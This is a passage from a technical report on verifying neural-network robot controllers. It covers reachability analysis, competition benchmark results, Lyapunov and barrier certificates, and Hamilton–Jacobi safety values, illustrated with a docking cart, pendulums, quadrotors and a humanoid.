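Each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation, so the tool also tracks states the robot can never reach. A larger set makes the network harder to bound, because more neurons can have inputs of either sign and the two lines bounding each of these neurons lie further apart. This widens the computed range of commands, which makes the next set larger.

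For the line-following robot starting in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 1] after one step, [−1, 1] after two and [−5, 1] after ten. The true set halves in width at every step and is only 1 mm wide after ten. Linear bounds reproduce the true set exactly.

More generally, suppose each step adds 1 mm of new error and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After n steps, the error in millimetres is

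1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹.

If L is 1.1, this comes to 1.16 m after 50 steps, or five seconds of driving for the cart. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 1 cm. A loop that brings nearby states closer together is therefore much easier to verify, provided that the tool's bounds are tight enough to capture the contraction. Interval arithmetic captures none of this contraction for the line-following robot.

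If the control loop is contracting, reachability analysis can give a proof without a time limit. Linear bounds show that a robot starting anywhere in [0, 1] moves into [0, 0.5], which lies inside [0, 1], so the robot can never leave [0, 1]. For most robots, a proof without a time limit requires a Lyapunov or barrier function, and the reachable set covers only the period for which the tool computed it.

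Short control periods make the problem worse because they add more rounds. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a cart balancing a pole gets a new command every 0.02 s, so a 10 s run has 500 rounds. Only CORA verified this benchmark, and only after its developers had shrunk the set of starting states to 40 per cent of its original length in each of four dimensions, leaving less than 3 per cent of the volume.

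Splitting the starting set helps here, as it does for a network alone, because errors grow more slowly from a smaller set. But the tool then has to track every piece through the whole run.

### What the tools proved in 2026

Sasaki and colleagues describe the 2026 competition for closed loops, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The networks had at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, which made them much smaller than the largest ones in VNN-COMP. The table gives the verdicts and computing times for some of the tasks. A dash means the tool reported no result.

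| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | Verified, 3.2 s | Verified, 2.9 s | Verified, 0.5 s | Verified, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | Unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Single pendulum | Verified, 4.1 s | Verified, 0.6 s | Verified, 4.1 s | Falsified, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | Unknown | Verified, 67 s | Verified, 825 s | – |
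| Double pendulum, "more robust" | Falsified, 5.6 s | Falsified, 1.2 s | Falsified, 0.4 s | – |

The verdicts are essentially the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which compared these four tools and a fifth on the same benchmarks. The main change is in speed. JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes instead of 40 on the "less robust" double pendulum, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model code.

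The quadrotor has twelve state variables. Within 5 s, it has to climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m and hold it. Its initial position and velocity can each be off by up to 0.4 in any direction. CROWN-Reach had to divide this starting set into 1,024 boxes, which probably accounts for much of its computing time. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting set a hundred times smaller in each of six dimensions. CORA succeeded, but none of the six tools in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues could decide this task. This may be because the comparison used a discrete-time version of the task, or because CORA's developers tuned its settings for each benchmark.

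**The docking task** has remained unsolved for years. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance,

in metres and metres per second. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows out of control within the 40 s of the task. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear form of the limit. A very thin margin may contribute. The nearest permitted starting point is 99 m from the target, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the fastest permitted start is at 0.396 m/s. An over-approximation that is 2 per cent too wide in speed is therefore enough to prevent a proof, even before the spacecraft has moved. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting velocities, which widens this margin to about 0.2 m/s, the tool verified the task in 7 s.

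**The double pendulum** has two controllers, and the one that failed is called "more robust". It has to keep both angles and both angular velocities between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s, but when all four start at 1.3, it breaks this limit within 18 control periods. The other controller has to keep them between −1.7 and 2 for a full second. Because the requirements differ, the failure does not show that the "more robust" controller is worse, only that a controller with a name or reputation for robustness still has to be checked for the property that matters.

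**The single pendulum** must be within 1 radian of upright by 0.5 s and must not cross upright before 1 s. In the benchmark, the network reads the state every 0.05 s and the motor holds each command until the next reading. Three tools proved that this model meets the requirement. immrax can only handle a network that acts continuously, and in that model a run from one corner of the starting set does not get within 1 radian of upright by 0.5 s. Both results are correct for their own models. The proof is more relevant because real controllers sample the state, but it assumes that readings arrive exactly every 0.05 s. If a small change in timing can reverse the result, an engineer should model the actual variation in timing before relying on the proof.

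In another benchmark, nine networks advise a pilot how fast to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration consistent with the advice. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft for ten steps, whatever the pilot chooses. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked a weaker claim by fixing the pilot's strategy. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, both tools verified the system for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but falsified it for one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The full requirement is therefore false, and the proof covers only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration.

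The starting sets are also small. In one benchmark, a car has to drive to a target from a starting region 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed. JuliaReach verified this in 7 s. If the units are metres, radians and seconds, covering one square metre, every heading and a speed range of 1 m/s would require about 25 million such regions. At 7 s each, verifying them would take more than five years on one machine. A large computing cluster could do it much faster, and larger regions might work in places, but a typical benchmark result still covers very little of what a robot might do.

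### Training a policy that is easier to prove

Two networks can behave identically and still differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. Suppose one computes 0.5·ReLU(x) with a single neuron, and another computes

10·ReLU(x) − 9.5·ReLU(x)

with two. For x between −0.5 and 1, the output of both runs from 0 to 0.5. Linear bounds find this range exactly for the first network. For the second, they replace each neuron by its own line and give [−3.17, 3.33], which is 13 times too wide. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the first network, since both earn the same reward in every state.

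A program called Relusplitter uses this effect to make harder test problems for VNN-COMP. It rewrites a network so that neurons that were always on or always off over the box can be either, without changing the network's output.

Training can also make a controller easier to bound. In the competition's navigation task, a robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 s. The task has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning and the other with set-based training, which represents uncertainty about each state by a set of states and updates the weights for the whole set at once. Set-based training favours networks whose commands vary little between neighbouring states, which usually makes them easier to bound.

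| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Verified, 412 s | Verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Verified, 135 s, 640 boxes | Verified, 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | No proof | Verified, 8 s |
| immrax | – | Verified, 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA was about 180 times as fast on the controller trained on sets as on the standard one, for which it had to split the starting set repeatedly. The advantage also appears with CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which compute their bounds in different ways, so it is unlikely to be specific to CORA. However, the comparison covers only one task and one pair of networks, and Sasaki and colleagues do not say whether the controller trained on sets drives as well as the standard one.

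Evidence from image classifiers suggests that training a network to be provably robust often makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained so that small changes to an image would provably not change the answer. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's full range classified 83.5 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. One with the same architecture, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2 per cent correctly. A robot's policy has far fewer inputs, so its performance may fall less, but a designer should measure the drop.

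The same experiments show that a network can be robust without being easy to verify. A wider version of the first network was more accurate on ordinary images, at 85.4 per cent, but the verifier proved robustness for only 60.3 per cent of the images, compared with 66.0 per cent for the narrower one. The verifier also ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of the images for the wider network and 6.6 per cent for the narrower one. If both networks are robust on all the undecided images, the wider one is more robust overall, at 74.6 per cent against 72.6 per cent. A designer who has to present a proof may still prefer the narrower network.

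Designers can also include the verifier's calculation in training. Li and colleagues point out that linear bounds are differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects them. The designer can then add a penalty for loose or unsafe bounds to the training objective, alongside the usual performance reward. As with any penalty, reward may outweigh this one, so the finished network still needs a full verification run.

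The reward also affects how easily a policy can be proved safe, because a policy that keeps a wide margin, like those Hao trained with a field penalty, needs less precise bounds. But training cannot widen every margin. In the docking task, the spacecraft can start within 0.007 m/s of its speed limit, and no reward can change that because the policy has not yet given a command. The engineer has to shrink the starting set, relax the limit or find a more precise tool.

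## Proving safety for unlimited time with Lyapunov and barrier functions

Engineers can prove that the cart never touches the obstacle, however long it runs, by finding a certificate instead of computing a reachable set. A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies certain inequalities at every state in a region. If those inequalities prevent the function from getting worse from one moment to the next, it can't get worse over any length of time, so engineers don't have to follow the runs through time. A barrier function certifies that the robot stays out of forbidden states, and a Lyapunov function certifies that it reaches a target. The cart needs a barrier function for □clear and a Lyapunov function for ◇□docked.

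### The cart's barrier function

A barrier function h has to meet three conditions:

- h ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- h < 0 at every forbidden state.
- Wherever h = 0, the closed loop makes h rise, or in simple cases like the cart at least does not make it fall.

A run from a starting state to a forbidden one would have to cross h = 0 on the way down, and the third condition prevents this.

For the cart, take h = d − v²/4 again, the distance left after full braking. The first term changes at the rate −v and the second at −uv/2, so

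h′ = −v − uv/2.

Under full braking, u = −2 and h′ = −v + v = 0, so h stays constant and the cart never crosses the boundary h = 0. Since v²/4 is never negative, d is always at least h.

The second condition fails when the cart is at rest against the obstacle, because h is then 0 instead of negative. Subtracting a 1 cm margin from h fixes this without changing h′.

A policy that always brakes fully would never dock. A more useful condition is h′ ≥ −αh at every state with h ≥ 0, where α is a positive number. This lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero, so it never gets there. With α = 1 per second, the condition for an approaching cart becomes

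u ≤ 2h/v − 2.

At 2 m/s, the cart may coast when it is 3 m away, but at 1.3 m away it must brake at 1.7 m/s² or harder. If the policy holds each command for 0.1 s, the designer checks how much the barrier function h changes over the full 0.1 s instead of checking its instantaneous rate of change.

A guarantee about an unfiltered robot requires a proof about its policy, not only about the plant. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies that at each state some allowed command satisfies the condition. A function with this property is called a control barrier function, and a run-time filter can use it to correct commands, but it does not show that a learned policy picks a suitable command. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the condition for one particular policy.

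### A Lyapunov function for docking

Suppose the cart should come to rest 0.4 m from the obstacle. Write r = d − 0.4 for the remaining distance, and let the policy command u = r − 2v, continuously for simplicity. A Lyapunov function V must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along the closed loop. One that works is

V = 2r² + (r − v)².

As a sum of squares, V is zero only when r and v are both zero. Substituting r′ = −v and v′ = r − 2v gives

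V′ = −2r² − 2v²,

which is negative everywhere except at the target.

This calculation leaves out the obstacle and the limits on u. To account for them, the designer restricts the claim to a sublevel set, the states where V is below some number. Since V only falls, a run that starts in the set stays in it. The smallest value of V at which the cart can touch the obstacle is 0.32, and the smallest at which the policy commands more than 2 m/s² is 0.89. The cart therefore docks from every state with V < 0.32 without touching the obstacle or exceeding its limits.

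A robot's region of attraction is the set of states from which it converges to its target. The set V < 0.32 is a certified part of that region, but it is rather small. It includes a cart at rest only if the cart is between 0.07 and 0.73 m from the obstacle. Solving the equations directly shows that the cart also docks safely from rest at 2.4 m, where V = 12.

### Why the check is an implication inside a box

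Nobody can do this algebra by hand for a neural network. Verifiers based on bound propagation can do the check, but they work on boxes, and sublevel sets have curved edges. These verifiers could prove that V decreases everywhere in a box around the target, but that condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

Checking that V decreases throughout the box is too weak because a run can leave the box while V is still falling. A cart 1 cm from the obstacle and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s hits it about 0.02 s later, even though V is decreasing. The check is also too strong because V may rise in a corner of the box that no run from the certified set visits. Li and colleagues warn in their tutorial that such a check is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

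The tutorial therefore states the condition as an implication. Let g(x) be the state one step after x. For every x in the box, if V(x) < ρ, then

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box,

where κ is a small positive number and ρ sets the size of the certified set. The verifier can settle a piece of the box by proving either that V ≥ ρ throughout it, which makes the "if" part false, or that the "then" part holds throughout it. It splits any piece for which it can prove neither. Once it has settled every piece, the argument for unlimited time is short. A state in the set leads to another state in the box with a lower V, which is therefore in the set too, and the same applies at every later step.

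In continuous time, the verifier bounds the rate of change of V instead. It must also show that the motion points inwards wherever the certified set touches a face of the box.

A larger ρ certifies more starting states. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, first verify the decrease throughout a box. They then set ρ just below the smallest value of V in a surrounding ring wide enough to contain every state the robot could reach by leaving the box in one step. The cart's limit of 0.32 came from the same method, with contact taking the place of leaving the box.

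### Training the policy and the certificate together

Usually V is a neural network too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train it together with the policy as follows:

1. They train the policy to imitate a standard linear controller, designed for the plant's behaviour near the target.
2. They keep the policy fixed and train V to decrease under it.
3. They train both networks to reduce the loss max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), where δ is the decrease they want at each step. Every ten rounds, a gradient search looks for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data.
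4. They pass both networks to a verifier. If it finds violations, they add those states to the data and go back to step 3.

This is called counterexample-guided training. The first two steps avoid starting joint training from random networks, which often fails because a random policy can make the closed loop unstable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also use network designs that make V zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights, so only the decrease in V remains to be verified.

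The loss in step 3 contains no reward. It has no term for energy or smooth motion, and it affects speed only through δ. A designer who cares about energy, smoothness or speed has to add reward terms, which compete with the decrease condition.

The objective also affects how large the certified region becomes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a result by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which is based on the sum of the robot's distance from the target over its whole future. This sum is finite if the robot converges fast enough and infinite if it never converges. Rescaled so that infinity becomes 1, the sum is a Lyapunov function, and the region of attraction is exactly the set of states where it is below 1. The sum closely resembles the long-run value in reinforcement learning, with distance as the cost.

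During training, their program draws states from both inside and outside its current estimate of the region, and enlarges the training box to include the states that successful runs pass through. Uniform sampling would rarely find the region, which fills less than 1 per cent of the box for a cart balancing a pole. When the researchers used random sampling instead, or skipped this stage and used only counterexamples, no training run produced a policy that passed even a simulation test.

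Training on the verifier's bounds works for certificates as well as for policies. In the tutorial, it produced a quadrotor controller that was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states, so a loss of zero proves that the barrier function is valid. The method found valid barrier functions for 13 systems with up to nine state variables, in 0.5 to 19 seconds on average. None of these systems included a learned policy.

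A certificate can be an ordinary formula instead of a neural network. Cao and colleagues ask a large language model to propose certificates and, for systems with inputs, policies, both written as formulas. Automatic solvers check the conditions they can handle, and the rest go to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This method verified 81 of 105 systems, including 22 for which the solvers alone could not complete the proof.

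### What verifiers have proved

The 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues show how the computation required grows with the number of state variables. The table compares α,β-CROWN with dReal, an older solver for nonlinear inequalities. The certified region is an area or volume in each system's own units, so it can't be compared between systems.

| System | State variables | Certified region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
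|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 303 | 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 58 | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 306 | 76,443 s | No verdict |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Only that it stays in a small set | 209,504 s | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | None, only simulated runs | – | – |

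The double integrator is the report's cart without the obstacle and with half the acceleration. Going from two state variables to four raised the verification time from a few seconds to 21 hours. The proof for the six-variable quadrotor took 58 hours and shows only that a drone already in a small set around its target stays there, not that a drone starting outside the set ever reaches it. The researchers blame products of uncertain quantities, which linear bounds enclose poorly.

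Verification of barrier functions with limits on the commands has reached a similar scale. Vertovec and colleagues verified six neural barrier functions in 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes each, and the slowest required about three million pieces. dReal could run on four of the six and timed out on two.

Some benchmarks also simplify the plant. The Lyapunov benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor. A proof then applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations requires a bound on the difference between the two.

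### How certificates fail

Every simulated run can converge even when the certificate is wrong. After only the first training stage, all sampled runs of the pole-balancing cart converged, but a gradient search still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, and formal verification failed. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million runs of the 12-variable quadrotor. All of them converged, but longer searches often still found violations.

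Most proofs also leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The decrease in V shrinks to zero there, so numerical bounds can't confirm that V strictly decreases. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that such a proof does not establish convergence to the target itself. Li and colleagues exclude a small sublevel set and prove that runs enter it and never leave. In their formally verified examples, this set fills less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region.

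The specification determines whether such an exclusion matters. Suppose the cart's proof leaves out the states with V ≤ 0.001, about 0.3 per cent of the certified area. A cart in that set could still be moving at almost 4 cm/s, but *docked* requires a speed of at most 1 cm/s, so the proof would not establish ◇□docked. To establish it, the proof would have to exclude no more than the states with V ≤ 0.00006.

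Excluding the neighbourhood can also hide a mistake in the controller. Li and colleagues tested a published controller for the double integrator and found that it commanded an acceleration of 0.37 at the target, where it should command zero. A cart with this controller would drive away from its docking point, so the claimed guarantee of convergence was void. Cao and colleagues rechecked 19 systems that earlier tools had verified under their own, sometimes relaxed, conditions. Under the exact conditions, 11 of the certificates passed, four failed and four were inconclusive.

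A valid certificate can still cover too small a region to be useful. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports a quadrotor for which part of the certified region is negligible. Samples suggested that the function's level could rise to 0.0019 before the drone reached the zero-thrust constraint, but the verifier ran out of budget above 0.0002. Better verification could raise the certified level to at most 0.0019, and going higher would require a different function or controller.

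### Limited commands and sudden contacts

Input limits can make the barrier condition impossible to satisfy. If the designer simply uses h = d, then h′ = −v, which does not contain u at all. When the cart is moving fast near the obstacle, no command can satisfy the condition. The function d − v²/4 works because it takes the braking limit into account, but it fails on the wet floor, where the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². There, full braking gives

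h′ = −v + 0.75v = −0.25v,

so h falls even when the cart does all it can. The designer has to use d − v²/3 instead, which certifies fewer states.

A verifier can check for this problem with little computation. When the commands enter the plant's equations linearly, as they do for the cart, h′ is also linear in them. The best command is then always at a corner of the allowed set, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, so the verifier only needs to try the corners. For the cart, these are u = −2 and u = 2.

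Contacts cause a different problem, because they can change a robot's velocity almost instantly. Suppose a trolley bumps the cart from behind and adds 0.5 m/s when the cart is 1.3 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s. The barrier function jumps from 0.3 m to −0.26 m without passing through zero, and a collision is now certain. The condition on h′ can't exclude this, since it applies only while the state changes smoothly. A proof must also show that if h ≥ 0 before any possible impact, then h ≥ 0 after it.

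The same difficulty arises whenever a legged robot puts a foot down or an arm touches a tabletop. Vertovec and colleagues' method assumes that the plant's equations are continuous, and none of the systems in the table makes or breaks contact. These results therefore provide little evidence about walking or manipulation.

### What a failed search means

If a search for a certificate fails, the robot may still be safe. A counterexample to the conditions rules out the candidate function, but not necessarily the policy. For the docking cart with the same policy as before, the natural-looking candidate V = r² + v² fails the strict condition because its rate of change is −4v², which is zero whenever the cart is at rest, even far from the target. The cart still docks, as the function 2r² + (r − v)² proves.

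The search may also cover too narrow a family of functions. Cao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and Fitzsimmons about a stable two-variable polynomial system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function. A program that tried only polynomials would never find a certificate for it. Even a broad search can miss a certificate that exists. For example, earlier tools verified two systems that Cao and colleagues' program left unresolved.

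Counterexamples that keep appearing in the same part of the state space after retraining can still be useful as starting points for simulation. If a simulated run ends in a collision, the policy is unsafe, at least in the model. The run doesn't show that every policy would fail from that starting state, because another might have braked earlier. To prove that a collision is unavoidable from a state, one has to show that every allowed sequence of commands leads to one. For the cart, the braking distance is enough to show this.

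## Finding the states from which safety is still possible

For the cart, the braking distance shows from which states safety is no longer possible. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds such states for robots that have no such simple formula. It calculates what the best possible controller could do against the worst possible disturbance, so the result depends on the robot's dynamics and limits, not on any particular policy.

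A designer whose policy has failed verification can use that answer to decide whether to retrain the policy or exclude the starting state from the claim.

### The safety value

The margin g of a state measures how far it is from failure, and is negative if the state has already failed. The cart's margin is d. The safety value V of a state is the smallest margin the robot will meet in the future if the controller keeps that margin as high as it can while the disturbance lowers it as much as it can. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the robot can avoid failure from a state exactly when V is zero or more.

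With no disturbance, the best an approaching cart can do is brake fully, which uses up its braking distance of v²/4. The smallest distance under the best control is therefore

V = d − v²/4.

This is the barrier function from the previous section, which now follows from the definition instead of from a good guess. (If the cart is already moving away, V is just d.)

If a sloping floor can accelerate the cart towards the obstacle by up to 0.5 m/s², only 1.5 m/s² of braking remains in the worst case, as on the wet floor, and V becomes d − v²/3. A cart 1.2 m away and moving at 2 m/s has a value of 0.2 m without the slope and −0.13 m with it. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, call the set of states from which some disturbance can force a failure within the time considered, whatever the controller does, the backward reachable tube.

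The time horizon has to be at least as long as the longest stop. A cart 0.9 m from an obstacle and moving towards it at 2 m/s hits it after about 0.7 s even under full braking, but a calculation that covers only 0.5 s gives this state a value of 0.15 m and so wrongly counts it as safe.

### The worst moment instead of the total

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, whereas the safety value takes a minimum. The difference shows in two runs of the cart, with distances in metres every two seconds:

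| Run | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | 10 s | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the obstacle and backs away | 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Approaches gently and stops | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 |

A learner that added up distances would rank the first run higher, because the later distances more than make up for the collision. With the minimum, nothing that happens after a collision can raise the score. The designer also doesn't have to choose how large a collision penalty should be. The minimum equals the robustness score of "always d ≥ 0" in signal temporal logic, so V is the best score that any controller can secure.

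However, this objective doesn't include a task. A cart that stays parked 2 m away gets the highest value possible from that position, even though it never docks. Reach-avoid versions of the method add a target that the robot has to reach safely, and other designers combine the safety value with an ordinary reward.

### What an exact calculation costs

The safety value obeys a recursion. In discrete time,

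V(x) = min{ g(x), best V(next x) },

where "best" means the highest value that the controller can secure against the worst disturbance. Take the cart at 1.3 m and 2 m/s, without a slope. One step of full braking leads to a state with value 0.30, and one step of full acceleration to a state with value −0.12. The better of these is 0.30, which is less than the present margin of 1.3, so V = 0.30. The recursion also identifies the safest command.

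A grid solver stores V at regularly spaced states. It starts with V = g and applies the recursion to every grid point again and again, and each pass extends the horizon by one step. The trouble is the number of points. With 100 per axis and four bytes per value:

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The cart | 10⁴ | 40 kB |
| 3 | A car at constant speed that only steers | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
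| 4 | A cart balancing a pole | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 6 | A quadrotor in a vertical plane | 10¹² | 4 TB |
| 12 | A quadrotor in three dimensions | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion TB |

Faster hardware helps only for the problems at the top of this table. Weekly and Bayen's solver for graphics processors takes 9 ms on a three-variable pursuit problem with 51 points per axis. A four-variable problem takes 16 ms with 31 points per axis and 220 ms with 51. At the 220 ms run's speed per point, 10¹² points would take about nine hours, not counting the shorter time steps that finer grids require.

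For small problems, the computation is fast enough for a robot to update its safe set when conditions change. A cart that detects a wet floor could replace d − v²/4, which assumes a dry floor, within a fraction of a second. Weekly and Bayen have not yet tested this on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission.

Even a grid solution is an approximation that approaches the exact answer only as the grid gets finer. On the four-variable problems, Weekly and Bayen's solver and a standard one disagreed by up to about 0.35 on a scale of roughly 2.6. States near the boundary should therefore count as undecided.

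### Why learning needs a discount

A neural network can store a value function without a grid, and reinforcement learning can train it from sampled states. But the recursion above is a poor training target because it has many wrong solutions. If an untrained network outputs −5 for every state, and no margin g is below −5, then min{g, −5} is −5 everywhere and the update changes nothing. Even a parked cart keeps a value of −5, which wrongly marks its failure as unavoidable. A grid solver avoids this by starting from V = g, but a network moves away from any such starting point during training.

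Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), best V(next x) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, and only the present margin counts. For a cart parked at 2 m, with γ = 0.99 and an initial estimate of −5, the first update gives 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (−5) = −4.93, and further updates carry the value up to 2. Each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This makes the update a contraction, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) had used a different discount to get the same property.

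Discounting shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The equation mixes the present margin into the value, and the present margin is never smaller than the worst one still to come, so the result is too optimistic. At 2 m/s, the cart needs 1 m to stop. With steps of 0.1 s, the discounted value changes sign at 0.96 m from the obstacle if γ = 0.99 and at 0.69 m if γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, a cart 0.8 m from the obstacle therefore counts as safe although it is certain to crash.

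Designers therefore raise γ towards 1 during training, but this slows the contraction. Reducing an error to a tenth of its size takes at most 22 exact updates at γ = 0.9, 229 at 0.99 and 2,301 at 0.999.

### An operator that keeps the boundary exact

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (July 2026) removed this conflict in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* by discounting each future margin before taking the minimum. They multiply the margin by e^(−ct), where t is the time until that margin occurs and c is a positive rate. This factor is always positive, so it can shrink a margin but cannot change its sign. A cart that must crash therefore has a negative value for every c. They proved that the matching update is still a contraction and that this value is its only solution. Their proofs are for reaching a target, but they note that the same arguments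 cover avoidance.

The boundary is exact, but the values on its safe side are very small. With c = 1 per second, 10 s left and margins capped at 2 m, no safe state can have a value above 2e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00009. Over unlimited time, every safe state has a value of exactly zero. A very small error in a trained network can therefore make a state with a slightly negative value appear safe.

El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training always converges. Their theorem covers exact updates, but a network only fits each update approximately, and fitting and updating together may not be a contraction. In their experiments, the learned boundary nevertheless matched a grid solution well. The test problem, a constant-speed car that must avoid a disc by steering alone, had three state variables and known equations.

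### Predicting falls on a humanoid

With one-step updates, information about a fall travels back through the training data one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets it travel further. For each training example, the method draws a random number of steps n, takes the worst safety signal recorded over those n steps, and sometimes includes the network's estimate for the state at the end. A parameter λ sets the average of n, which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99. The chance of including the network's estimate falls as n grows, which makes the update a contraction without discounting the safety signal.

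The method evaluates one fixed policy, so its value shows whether that policy will fail, and another policy might still have saved the robot. Chen and colleagues used it on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a trained walking policy. They disturbed the robot with pushes and thrown balls, then counted how often the network gave a "safe" value to a state that led to a violation:

| Test | One-step discounted method | λ = 0.99 | Trained on the outcomes of complete runs |
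|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Slopes and stairs, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Pushes, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

The improvement over the one-step method is large in every row. Part of it may reflect faster learning, since training lasted only 2,000 steps. On the real robot, however, the network still missed a fifth of the states that led to a violation after a push and almost a third of those in the ball test. For the pushes, a shorter look-ahead (λ = 0.5) did slightly better, missing 18.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy body sensors make the distant future too hard to predict. Such a network can give useful early warnings, but it cannot guarantee that a state it classifies as safe is safe.

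### Eighty dimensions and a racing car

Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, return to the full question of the best control against the worst disturbance. Reinforcement-learning solvers usually train the controller, the disturbance and the value together, so each learns from two others that keep changing. Feng and colleagues train in an order that avoids this:

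1. They cut the horizon into windows and begin with the last one, because the value at the very end is simply the margin.
2. For each sampled state, they simulate one step with each command at its upper and then its lower limit, and keep whichever gives the higher value. For disturbances they keep the lower.
3. They train one network to imitate these choices and another to satisfy the recursion.
4. They correct the finished window against simulated runs, freeze it, and use it as the end point for the window before.

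The second step tries only the limits for the same reason that a verifier of barrier functions tries only the corners of the allowed set. This step only compares values, whereas solvers that work with the differential equation need accurate slopes.

The largest test had 80 state variables. The network misjudged 2.1 per cent of the states from which the goal was out of reach, while a reinforcement-learning solver misjudged 25.6 per cent. A solver based on the differential equation did as well as the network. Feng and colleagues knew the right answers because the test system breaks down into simple parts, so the results are little evidence of how these methods would perform on a robot with 80 interacting variables.

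The methods differed more clearly on a quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate. The new solver classed 3.7 per cent of the state space as safe, and a statistical check that tolerates 1 per cent failures confirmed nearly all of it. The same check confirmed no safe states for either rival method. The safe set is small mainly because, from most random starting states, the drone cannot avoid breaking its speed limits.

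For racing, the input was a 128 × 128-pixel overhead image of the track, plus the car's speed and a few other readings. Feng and colleagues trained on 20 simulated tracks and used the learned value to correct a badly tuned driver. The corrected driver never crashed in 50 trials of 40 s on the training tracks and another 50 on new ones, while the uncorrected driver crashed in 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on the new ones. A small physical car collided three times in one lap of a new track without the correction, then drove ten laps with it without a collision. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position and the software drew the image from a map, so the car did not have to recognise the track from a camera.

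These are good results for a controller, but a car with a 4 per cent chance of crashing in each trial would still have a 13 per cent chance of completing all 50 without a crash.

### Using the safety value in the training objective

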